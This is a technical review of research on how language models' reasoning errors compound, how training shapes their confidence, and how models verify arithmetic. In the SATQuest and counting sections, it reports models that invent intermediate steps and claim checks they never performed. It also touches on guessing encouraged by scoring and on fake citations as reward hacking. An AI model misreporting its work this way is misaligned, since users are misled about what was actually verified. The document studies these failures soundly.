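Here k of the n tokens are key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key and non-key tokens. Suppose that a text of 100 tokens includes 10 key ones with an error rate of 10%, and that the others are never wrong. The chance that the whole text is correct is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, about the same as before. But if a text of 1,000 tokens contains only 20 key ones, the chance is 12%, whereas the simple formula gives 0.004%. This objection is weaker for a long calculation than for an essay, because each new step of arithmetic adds digits that the model can get wrong.

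Another assumption is that errors are independent. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists and adding long numbers, with 200,000 prompts in all. The independent formula did not fit the results well. They propose instead that small errors in the attention mechanism accumulate over the length of the task, and that the output goes wrong when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the output can drift toward a wrong token. With q = 2 it simplifies to

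accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this with the independent formula, with r chosen so that both give 67% at length 20.

| Length | Independent steps, 98% reliable | Accumulating errors, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 100% |
| 10 | 82% | 99% |
| 20 | 67% | 67% |
| 40 | 45% | 24% |
| 100 | 13% | 4% |

If errors accumulate in this way, a model's accuracy on short problems can be a poor predictor of its accuracy on somewhat longer ones. The formula fitted most of the tasks closely but failed completely on one. The evidence for the mechanism is indirect because Raju and Netrapalli measured the models' accuracy and did not examine their activations.

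### Mistakes in the text lead to more mistakes

One error can also lead to others because the model's earlier mistakes become part of its input. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed this early on with ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models often stated a wrong answer first and then justified it with further false claims. When shown these claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own as wrong and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The models had evidently made many of these mistakes to stay consistent with what they had already written.

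Sinha and colleagues measured the effect on arithmetic. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its value and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. But by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested without reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

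Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs got longer. A turn counts as right if the model correctly adds the new value to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying a wrong number forward, as in 75 × 4 = 300, does not lower accuracy. To find out whether the drop came from the longer text or from the model's own mistakes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

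Both explanations were partly right. When the history contained no errors, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, but the drop was smaller in larger models, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were close to perfect. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy fell further, even in these models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

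Asking the models to write out their steps did not remove the effect, and asking them to check their earlier totals gave mixed results. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with their trained reasoning mode switched on. Their accuracy did not drop even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern. Another is that the setup deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their earlier answers when they reasoned again. The result is encouraging for long conversations, but it does not show what happens when the mistake is in the reasoning the model is still writing.

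The model's uncertainty may also fade after the first mistake. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied long factual answers from Qwen3 models. Uncertainty about the next token rose sharply at the first false claim, then halved within one token. In the model with 8 billion parameters, a claim was 1.71 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, compared with 1.08 times in the smallest model. The larger model still made fewer false claims overall.

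Chakrabarti also applied semantic entropy, a detector that measures how much resampled answers differ in meaning. False claims that directly followed another false claim were almost four times as common as those that came first in a series, but their scores were 28% to 34% lower. These were factual claims, so the figures may not carry over to mathematics. If the same pattern held in the pen problem, the score would be lower at "300" than at "75".

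### How often models recover

The compounding formula also assumes that one wrong step ruins the answer, which is often untrue in the long traces of reasoning models. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps which steps in a trace depend on which others, and finds that only 14.4% of wrong steps lead to a wrong final answer. Another 79.6% have no connection to the final answer, for instance because the model tried an approach and dropped it. If only 14.4% of wrong steps mattered in the 20-step example, the chance of a right answer would rise from 67% to 94%. A detector that flags every wrong step would therefore raise many alarms in traces that end in a right answer.

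Models can also notice an error and correct it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps and false facts at five points in the reasoning traces of nine open models, then had each model finish the solution eight times. Most models nearly always reached the right answer in a majority of these attempts, although they recovered less well from early insertions, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. After an insertion, the models expressed doubt more often, with phrases such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right."

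This kind of doubt seems to help. When another model paraphrased the reasoning without changing its content, the share of doubtful sentences fell from about 15% to 7%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. A model may thus be less likely to recover from a mistake when its reasoning sounds more certain. However, the mathematics test used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so they were capable of finding the right answer.

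In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared inserted errors with natural ones. They inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On school word problems, the three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though their written reasoning kept the mistake and ended in a wrong result. Qwen3-4B more often corrected the mistake in writing.

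The models seldom recovered in this way from wrong results they had reached themselves. The best case was an 8-billion-parameter model on the same kind of problem. Its reasoning reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of responses, and it still gave the right answer in about one in nine of these (1.9% of all responses). This count understates overall recovery because it leaves out slips that a model corrected before the end of its reasoning.

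The distinction between improbable and probable slips may explain this. A model that can solve a problem would probably never have written 3 + 4 = 6, so inserting that error conflicts with what the model would otherwise predict. A natural error that survives to the end of the reasoning is more likely to be one the model rates as probable, and the model may rate it as probable again when it checks. Neither study measured the probability of the errors, so this remains a conjecture. If it is right, tests with inserted errors overstate how well models recover from their own confident mistakes.

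### Invented steps in harder logic problems

In the pen problem, valid steps follow a single false one. In some failures on symbolic problems, the model instead reports work it has not done. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) examined this in *SATQuest*, using problems about logical formulas. Each formula is a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false". In the simplest task, the model has to find values that satisfy every condition. In harder tasks, it has to find values that satisfy as many conditions as possible, or a minimal set of conditions that causes a contradiction.

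The error audit used 20 pairs of formulas with four tasks on each, for a total of 80 problems. Three reasoning models, o3-mini, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, answered every problem, giving 240 responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the errors, and a human expert checked 10% of the cases. A plain slip was a mostly honest attempt with a concrete mistake. An invented step was a made-up intermediate state or check, or a logical rule that does not exist. The table gives the number of responses with each kind of error, out of 60 per task. Some responses contained both kinds.

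| Task | Plain slips | Invented states, checks or rules |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy every condition | 12 | 27 |
| Satisfy as many conditions as possible | 14 | 29 |
| Remove a minimal set to make the rest consistent | 2 | 54 |
| Find a minimal contradictory set | 7 | 46 |
| All 240 responses | 35 | 156 |

Invented steps became more common as the problems got harder. Zhao and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of decisions that a conventional solver program needed. From the easiest third of the range to the hardest, the share of responses with invented steps rose from 10% to 69% for o3-mini, from 52% to 100% for QwQ-32B, and from 66% to 88% for DeepSeek-R1.

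The exact split between the two kinds of error is less certain than the trend. A model's false statement that a condition was satisfied counted as an invented check, but it could also come from misreading one variable, which would be a plain slip. With only 20 responses per model and task, changing a few labels would shift the percentages noticeably. The audit also did not record token probabilities, so it does not show how confident the models were when they invented a step.

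Claims of checking also appear in traces from much easier tasks. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examines 697 wrong traces from tasks that involve counting. In one, a model had to handle 37 items, well within its usual range, and arrived at 36. Its trace contained no counting, only assurances such as "I've performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count". But missing work does not prove an answer is wrong. Of 80 correct answers to problems beyond the models' usual range, 30 also came without any written count. For those 30, the model must have guessed or done the work in its activations, where a reader cannot check it.

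## How training affects confidence in wrong answers

A model that has not counted the items in a list could admit this instead of claiming to have checked. Whether training encourages such admissions depends on how developers score answers. Most mathematics tests give one point for a right answer and none for any other response, including "I don't know". Developers often use the same scoring as the reward when they train models on problems with checkable answers.

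### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this incentive is why models still state falsehoods after developers have trained them to be more reliable. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including two sets of competition mathematics, graded answers this way.

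They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. At 90% it earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a slip. The version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), has 3.)

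This argument explains why a model answers when it could abstain, but not why a wrong answer would have a high probability. If a model spreads its probability over five answers and guesses one, the guess may sound confident, but asking the question repeatedly would produce different answers.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the explanation altogether. They argue that a transformer must always continue the text and has no internal representation of what it doesn't know, so no scoring rule can teach it when to abstain. Their evidence is that an external program, which checks answers against a store of facts, blocked every false answer in their tests. This does not prove that better incentives would fail, and their claim about internal representations conflicts with the probe results of Orgad and colleagues. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*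 (2026) makes the narrower criticism that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentives as causes but do not separate the two experimentally.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt has had little effect on existing models. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini that a mistake would lose them between 0.1 and 100 points. At 100 points, answering raises the expected score only above 99% confidence, yet the models almost never abstained. The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, replacing answers with abstentions when the model's stated confidence was too low. On a set of very hard expert questions, this raised GPT-5-nano's score from −0.69 to almost 0. Always abstaining would also have scored 0, so much of the gain may come from answering less often.

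Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small open models responded to the wording of the prompt but hardly at all to the threshold. On factual questions, adding a line that offered "I abstain" as a reply raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. These results don't refute the incentive explanation, because the models' earlier training may have rewarded guessing.

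Changing the reward during training seems to work better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models some credit for answering "I don't know", including on competition mathematics problems. With moderate credit, the models made significantly fewer mistakes without a severe loss of performance.

### What the training rewards

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually works with groups of attempts at the same problem. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, describe a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several solutions to one problem, eight in their experiments. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward r of 1 or 0. Each solution then gets a score, called its advantage:

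A = (r − m) / σ

where m is the mean reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others.

Suppose the model works out 47 × 68 eight times and gets the right answer, 3,196, twice and 3,186 six times. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58, which makes the right answer more likely.

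If all eight solutions end in the wrong answer 3,186, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Every advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A mistake that the model makes 98% of the time appears in all eight solutions in 85% of groups (0.98⁸), while one that it makes half the time does so in only 0.4%. So training on a problem corrects uncertain errors much more readily than confident ones, although training on other problems may still teach the model the step it gets wrong.

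The reward also does not correct the model's stated confidence. If the model says it is 99% sure of the wrong answer 3,186, it earns 0, the same as if it had said 60%. Training can still change how the model expresses confidence, because those words may be part of a rewarded solution, but the reward does not push stated confidence toward the model's actual success rate.

### How the range of answers narrows

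Many problems have several correct solutions, and a reward based only on correctness does not favor variety among them. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that a model gets the full reward however it divides its probability among correct solutions, so Ma and colleagues are wrong to claim that every optimal model puts all its probability on a single one. Training can still narrow the range of solutions a model writes, because a solution it already writes often gets more chances to earn a reward and so becomes even more common.

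Such training usually makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models before and after training on six mathematics benchmarks. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a single attempt rose by 13%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose only from 75.4% to 76.0%. Much of the narrowing in the range of solutions happened at the first calculation. Given a first step that the original model had found but the trained model no longer wrote, the trained model finished 85% of these solutions correctly on GSM8K. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that models with 1 to 14 billion parameters lost more correct solutions than they gained. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the narrowing was generally stronger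 when the training problems were less varied.

Training can also make a model repeat the same wrong answer. Suppose a type of problem calls for one of two formulas, and the model cannot tell which. Formula A is right for 60% of these problems and formula B for the rest. If the model uses A 60% of the time, it is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. If it always uses A, it is right in 60%, so the reward favors doing that. On each of the other 40% of problems, the model then gives the same wrong answer every time. Each group of eight sampled answers is now all right or all wrong, so the advantages are all 0 and training does not correct the errors.

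Researchers measure the spread of final answers with answer-level entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of samples that end in a particular answer. If all samples agree, H is 0. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) measured this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three American competitions. Training lowered it from 2.56 to 1.64 on the AMC 2023 and from 4.26 to 3.48 on the harder AIME 2024, but hardly changed it on the AIME 2025 (4.90 to 4.88).

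*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) provides the most direct evidence about wrong answers. It sampled 256 responses per question from two Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. After training, the answers were less varied (lower in entropy) at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the original models almost never solved. On those questions, the trained models often concentrated on wrong answers. Some errors had therefore become more repeatable, although the 256 samples did not necessarily all agree.

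### Calibration before and after training

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on mathematics problems using a reward that depended only on correctness. The table shows the results before and after training. The accuracy figures come from the runs that used token probability. AUROC here measures how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

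| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error (token probability) | AUROC (token probability) | Calibration error (stated confidence) | AUROC (stated confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.7% → 90.4% | 0.075 → 0.054 | 0.743 → 0.726 | 0.115 → 0.105 | 0.566 → 0.475 |
| AMC 2023 | 63.2% → 76.1% | 0.204 → 0.160 | 0.832 → 0.850 | 0.370 → 0.277 | 0.567 → 0.519 |
| AMC 2024 | 49.4% → 63.9% | 0.329 → 0.264 | 0.759 → 0.693 | 0.492 → 0.370 | 0.627 → 0.544 |
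| AIME 2024 | 27.5% → 42.5% | 0.461 → 0.370 | 0.750 → 0.736 | 0.534 → 0.515 | 0.674 → 0.556 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% → 29.2% | 0.486 → 0.469 | 0.796 → 0.742 | 0.665 → 0.593 | 0.612 → 0.568 |

Calibration error fell on every test, but it can fall without the model getting better at judging its own answers. If a model's stated confidence is always 98%, its calibration error is 0.48 when half its answers are right and 0.38 when 60% are. AUROC avoids this problem because it measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It fell in nine of the ten comparisons, and after training it was little better than chance.

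The paper nevertheless concludes that training made the model more overconfident. Average confidence did rise, from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. The other evidence is a measure that counts only the gaps where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probability but fell for stated confidence. Many of the published values for this measure are also larger than the calibration error, which is impossible by definition. The loss of ranking is therefore better supported than the growth in overconfidence.

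*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern for stated confidence in Qwen2.5-7B. Training on 15,000 mathematics problems raised the model's average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 56.1% to 72.9%. Calibration error fell from 0.39 to 0.26, but AUROC also fell, from 0.56 to 0.47. On tests in other subjects, calibration error rose from 0.45 to 0.49 even though accuracy improved slightly.

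In another experiment, the model was trained on questions that require combining facts from several passages. On six other tests, two of them in mathematics, its accuracy hardly changed but it became more confident, and its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

Other kinds of training can also have this effect. Moon compared successive versions of four open models on multiple-choice questions. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 9.3 percentage points from the versions trained to imitate sample answers to those then trained on preferences between answers.

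### When longer reasoning helps

Models that reason at length before answering often state their confidence more accurately than their non-reasoning counterparts. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found this mainly in models with about 32 billion parameters, and the advantage was larger in bigger models. But forcing a model to reason longer did not reliably improve its calibration, and reasoning models still seldom stated a confidence below 55%.

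A long reasoning trace can be a sign that the answer is wrong. On difficult science and other graduate-level questions, *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer traces tended to have lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, particularly in DeepSeek-R1. In smaller models, calibration got slightly worse once a trace passed 10,000 tokens. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), asking models to criticize their own reasoning improved calibration for some models but made Claude more overconfident.

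These findings are compatible with a correctness-only reward damaging calibration. Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in their training, but they also benefit from working through the problem, and comparing the two kinds of model doesn't separate these effects. Damani and colleagues separated them on their multi-passage questions. When they asked the model with correctness-only training to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Training with a reward for accurate confidence reduced the error to 0.03.

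### Rewards that include confidence

Their reward adds a term for the stated confidence q:

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with 95% confidence earns −0.90, and one with 20% confidence earns −0.04. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of success.

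Some penalties for bad confidence estimates can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than a real attempt. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right earns at most 0.5 − ln 2 ≈ −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that rescaling Kalai and colleagues' threshold rule and averaging it over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the same reward as the squared penalty. A user can then pick a threshold after training and discard answers whose stated confidence falls below it.

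This reward can also affect mistakes that a correctness-only reward doesn't. If all eight attempts at 47 × 68 wrongly give 3,186, but one states 60% confidence and the others 95%, the first earns −0.36 and the others −0.90. Training then makes the model less confident in the mistake, though it doesn't fix the multiplication.

The table compares this reward with other methods on the three mathematics tests. The last column gives the average calibration error on five tests in other subjects.

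| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| The same model with a linear probe | 72.9% | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| The same model with a second model as classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| The same reward after practice on sample analyses of uncertainty | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.18 |

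The new reward greatly improved stated confidence with almost no loss of accuracy on mathematics. Adding practice on sample analyses helped further, but accuracy in other subjects was 7 points lower than without it. The probe, a linear classifier that read the final layer of the correctness-only model, could partly separate right from wrong answers, although the model's own statements could not. In other subjects, however, the probe's AUROC was only 0.53.

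Ma and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy when they trained Qwen3-8B with the combined reward. It solved 32.8% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 40.0% for a model that also had to state its confidence but was rewarded only for correctness. But it did better on three of the other four tests, and its average was only 0.9 points lower. Their own method rewards the solution and the confidence statement separately, so that each reward changes only its own part of the text, and it reached an average accuracy of 60.8% with a calibration error of 0.128. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) trains the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead of a written number, and reports better accuracy and calibration than the alternatives it tested in mathematics and programming.

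### New confident errors or old ones left behind

Training can raise the proportion of a model's errors that are confident without adding any confident errors. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 problems wrong, 20 of them confidently. If training fixes 25 of the uncertain errors and changes nothing else, 20 of the remaining 25 errors are confident. The proportion rises from 40% to 80%, although the number of confident errors is the same.

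Damani and colleagues' results on stated confidence in mathematics fit this explanation fairly well. If a model's stated confidence were 95% on every answer before training and 99% afterward, its calibration errors would almost exactly match those they measured. If Qwen2.5-7B behaved like this, nearly all its errors were already confident before training, and training reduced them from 44 to 27 per 100 answers while slightly raising its stated confidence.

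When confidence is measured by agreement across samples, there is better evidence that training also creates confident errors. After training, the small Qwen models in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* gave less varied answers even to questions they had almost never solved, so some of their scattered mistakes must have become more consistent. Correctness-only training therefore seems to remove many uncertain errors and make some of the remaining ones more repeatable. These studies report averages over many questions, so they do not show how many individual errors changed from uncertain to confident.

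## Why a model can compute a sum and still accept a wrong one

A model could catch some of the errors that training leaves behind by checking its own work. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found that small models often fail to do this even for simple sums, where they only have to compare their own result with the written one. The models usually accepted solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples," although every model could complete "5 + 8 =" correctly.

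### One wrong number or two

The four models were Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and a version of that Qwen model trained for mathematics. Each prompt contained a word problem and a solution, and ended with "The above reasoning is", so the model's next word was its verdict, such as "valid" or "invalid". The researchers wrote eight templates and varied the names, objects and numbers. Every problem required adding two single-digit numbers with a two-digit sum, and every error replaced that sum with another number from 10 to 19.

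Each solution states the sum twice, once in the equation and once in the closing sentence, and the error could be in either place or in both. The prompts came in pairs, one with an error and one without, and the model got a pair right only if it judged both solutions correctly. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right, and a model that always answered "valid" would get none.

| Model | Error in the equation only (16, then 13 apples) | Error in the closing sentence only (13, then 16 apples) | Error in both (16, then 16 apples) |
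|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 59% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 86% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 89% | 41% |

When the prompt stopped at the equals sign, all four models gave the right sum every time, so an inability to add doesn't explain the low scores in the last column. If only one of the two numbers is wrong, the solution contradicts itself, and a model can detect this without doing any arithmetic. If both are wrong in the same way, the model has to do the arithmetic to find the error. The model trained for mathematics was the best at finding contradictions and the worst at finding repeated errors.

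### How to find the parts that do the checking

Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the circuit behind the verdicts, a small set of connections between model components that is enough to reproduce the behavior. Their basic tool was activation patching, which Nikankin and colleagues also used in their study of arithmetic. The model runs on a correct solution, but one activation is replaced by its counterpart from a run on the same solution with an error. If the replacement shifts the gap between the scores of "invalid" and "valid" toward "invalid", that activation carries information about the error.

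Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 84,715 connections at each token position, and testing them one by one would take a separate run for each. The researchers therefore used a faster approximation called edge attribution patching. It needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the gap is to every activation at once. The estimate for one activation is

effect ≈ (z_error − z_correct) × ∂P/∂z

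where z is the activation in each of the two runs and P is the gap between the scores. The derivative comes from the run on the correct solution. Suppose an activation is 2.0 with the error and 0.5 without it, and the gap grows by 0.4 for each unit of activation. The estimated effect is then 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The method assumes that the effect grows in a straight line, so it can be wrong when the activation changes a lot.

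For each template, the researchers ranked the connections by estimated effect and added them in that order until the resulting circuit alone reproduced 99% to 101% of the model's score gap. This took between 100 and 900 connections. They then kept only the connections that recurred across templates. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this left 245 connections for errors in the equation and 53 for errors in the closing sentence, with 49 in both sets. Most of the important connections were in the middle layers, at the position of the final number.

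### Heads that compare digits

These components include attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. Qwen-2.5-1.5B reads a number one digit at a time. One head in layer 12 attends strongly from a digit of the final number to the corresponding digit in the equation, but only if the two digits match. If the equation gives 16 and the final number is 13, the head links the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3. If both numbers are 16, the head links both pairs of digits, just as it does in a correct solution where both are 13.

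Bertolazzi and colleagues call these consistency heads, and they found some in all four models. The heads detect whether two written numbers match, but they don't check whether 5 + 8 is 16.

To test whether the heads affect the verdict, the researchers ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on solutions with a repeated error. They replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from solutions that had the error only in the equation. The model then detected many more of the repeated errors. Patching two to six heads had a similar effect in the other models. As a control, they patched the same number of randomly chosen heads.

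The experiment shows that these few heads can control the verdict, but the inserted signal was stronger than any the heads produce on their own. The researchers multiplied the inserted patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, while a token's attention weights normally add up to 1. The patch also gave the model no information about 5 + 8. The model reached the right verdict only because the patch made the heads behave as if the two written numbers differed.

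The researchers also searched for their circuits only on prompts that the model had judged correctly, and a circuit that explains a model's successes may not explain its failures. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested several circuits for a task in which GPT-2 small must work out which of two people receives something. The circuits chose the same answer as the full model on 97% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong. This is less of a concern for the consistency heads, because Bertolazzi and colleagues also patched them on solutions that the models misjudged.

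### The right sum arrives too late

The models can add 5 and 8, but the result does not affect their verdict, possibly because they compute it too late. Bertolazzi and colleagues trained linear probes to read the correct sum from hidden states while the models processed solutions with a repeated error. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers, while the six consistency heads are earlier, in layers 12 and 13.

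Information in a transformer moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back to a lower layer. If the model computes 13 in layer 22 while reading the equation, layer 23 can use that result at any later token, but layer 12 cannot. By the time the sum is available, the middle layers have already compared the written numbers.

The researchers tested this explanation by moving the information to an earlier layer themselves. At the first digit of the written sum, the model has read "5 + 8 = 1" and is about to predict the next digit, which should be 3. They took the hidden state from layer 22 there and added it to layer 1 at the following token, the wrong digit 6. This presumably let the middle layers use the right digit when comparing the numbers.

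The paper reports an accuracy improvement of "around 81%" on repeated errors. This almost certainly means percentage points, though the paper doesn't specify, and would put accuracy at about 93%. A relative gain of 81% would raise accuracy only from 12% to about 22%, too little to support the paper's claim that the gap closed. Accuracy on errors in the equation alone did not fall much.

The other models fit the explanation less neatly. Llama-3.2-3B improved only modestly when the researchers moved a higher-layer state to a lower layer. In Phi-3-Mini, probes could already read the sum fairly well in the middle layers, which may be why that model caught the most repeated errors. But probes also had moderate success in the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, which caught the fewest. In the abstract of the published version, Bertolazzi and colleagues limit their conclusion to smaller models.

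### Correctness or agreement

When a model calls a wrong solution valid, its activations may still contain the right answer. The higher layers of these models contained it, and *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also decoded correct answers from hidden states. A hidden-state detector could therefore catch an error that the model accepts.

But a probe on the middle layers might learn to recognize agreement between numbers instead of correctness. This is an inference from the study, which did not train an error detector. If many of the wrong solutions in the probe's training data contain numbers that don't match, the probe could get a good AUROC by reading the output of the consistency heads, but it would miss a consistent error such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." Such errors are common in practice because models usually carry a wrong number forward, as in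 the pen problem, where 75 led to 300. A fair test would include wrong solutions that are consistent throughout and correct ones that contain a mismatch, such as a misprint.

Phan and colleagues compared runs in which a model reached the right answer despite an inserted mistake with runs in which all the reasoning was correct. A linear probe on the final answer's hidden states separated the two kinds of run almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.996. They interpret the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups as a "critique vector" that represents the model's ability to detect errors. However, the final answer contradicted the written reasoning only in the runs with a mistake, so the probe may partly have detected this contradiction.

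Whatever the vector represents, it affects how well the models catch mistakes. When Phan and colleagues added it to the hidden states of Qwen3-4B, accuracy on school word problems with inserted errors rose from 77% to almost 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. On a standard set of harder problems without inserted errors, adding it changed the accuracy of the four models by between −0.2 and +1.4 points. So the models may not fully use their ability to detect errors, but adding the vector did little to reduce the errors they make on their own.

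### Larger models as checkers

Larger models are better at detecting a wrong number in the working. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted mathematical errors into written reasoning and found that accuracy fell by 18% on average, but by 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for Qwen3-235B. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, carried the wrong value forward without flagging it.

Agreement can still influence the verdicts of larger models, even when they reason at length before deciding. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) had three reasoning models judge 720 correct solutions to exam and competition problems, along with altered copies. The judges were DeepSeek V4-Flash, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The table shows how often the judges accepted each version.

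| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle changed | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The version in the last row contains more errors than the one above it, but V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted it more often. A judge that relied only on the mathematics would have no reason to prefer it. The smallest judge accepted it less often, but accepted most wrong answers in either case.

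The second row is weaker evidence because the researchers did not check whether later steps used the changed number, and a judge may reasonably have treated the change as a slip in a solution with the right answer. V4-Flash also rejected 75% of the solutions with a consistent wrong answer, so it cannot have relied on agreement alone. It probably solved many of the problems itself.

These judges were marking other models' work. With a model's own work, it also matters whose mistake it appears to be. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own response and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The gap between the two is

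blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60% of cases when the user made the error and in 20% when the model made it. Its blind spot is 1 − 20/60, or 67%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Tsui also found a direction in the hidden states of two of these models that reflects whether text belongs to the user's turn or the model's. Shifting the activations toward the user's side made the models correct more of the errors in their own responses.

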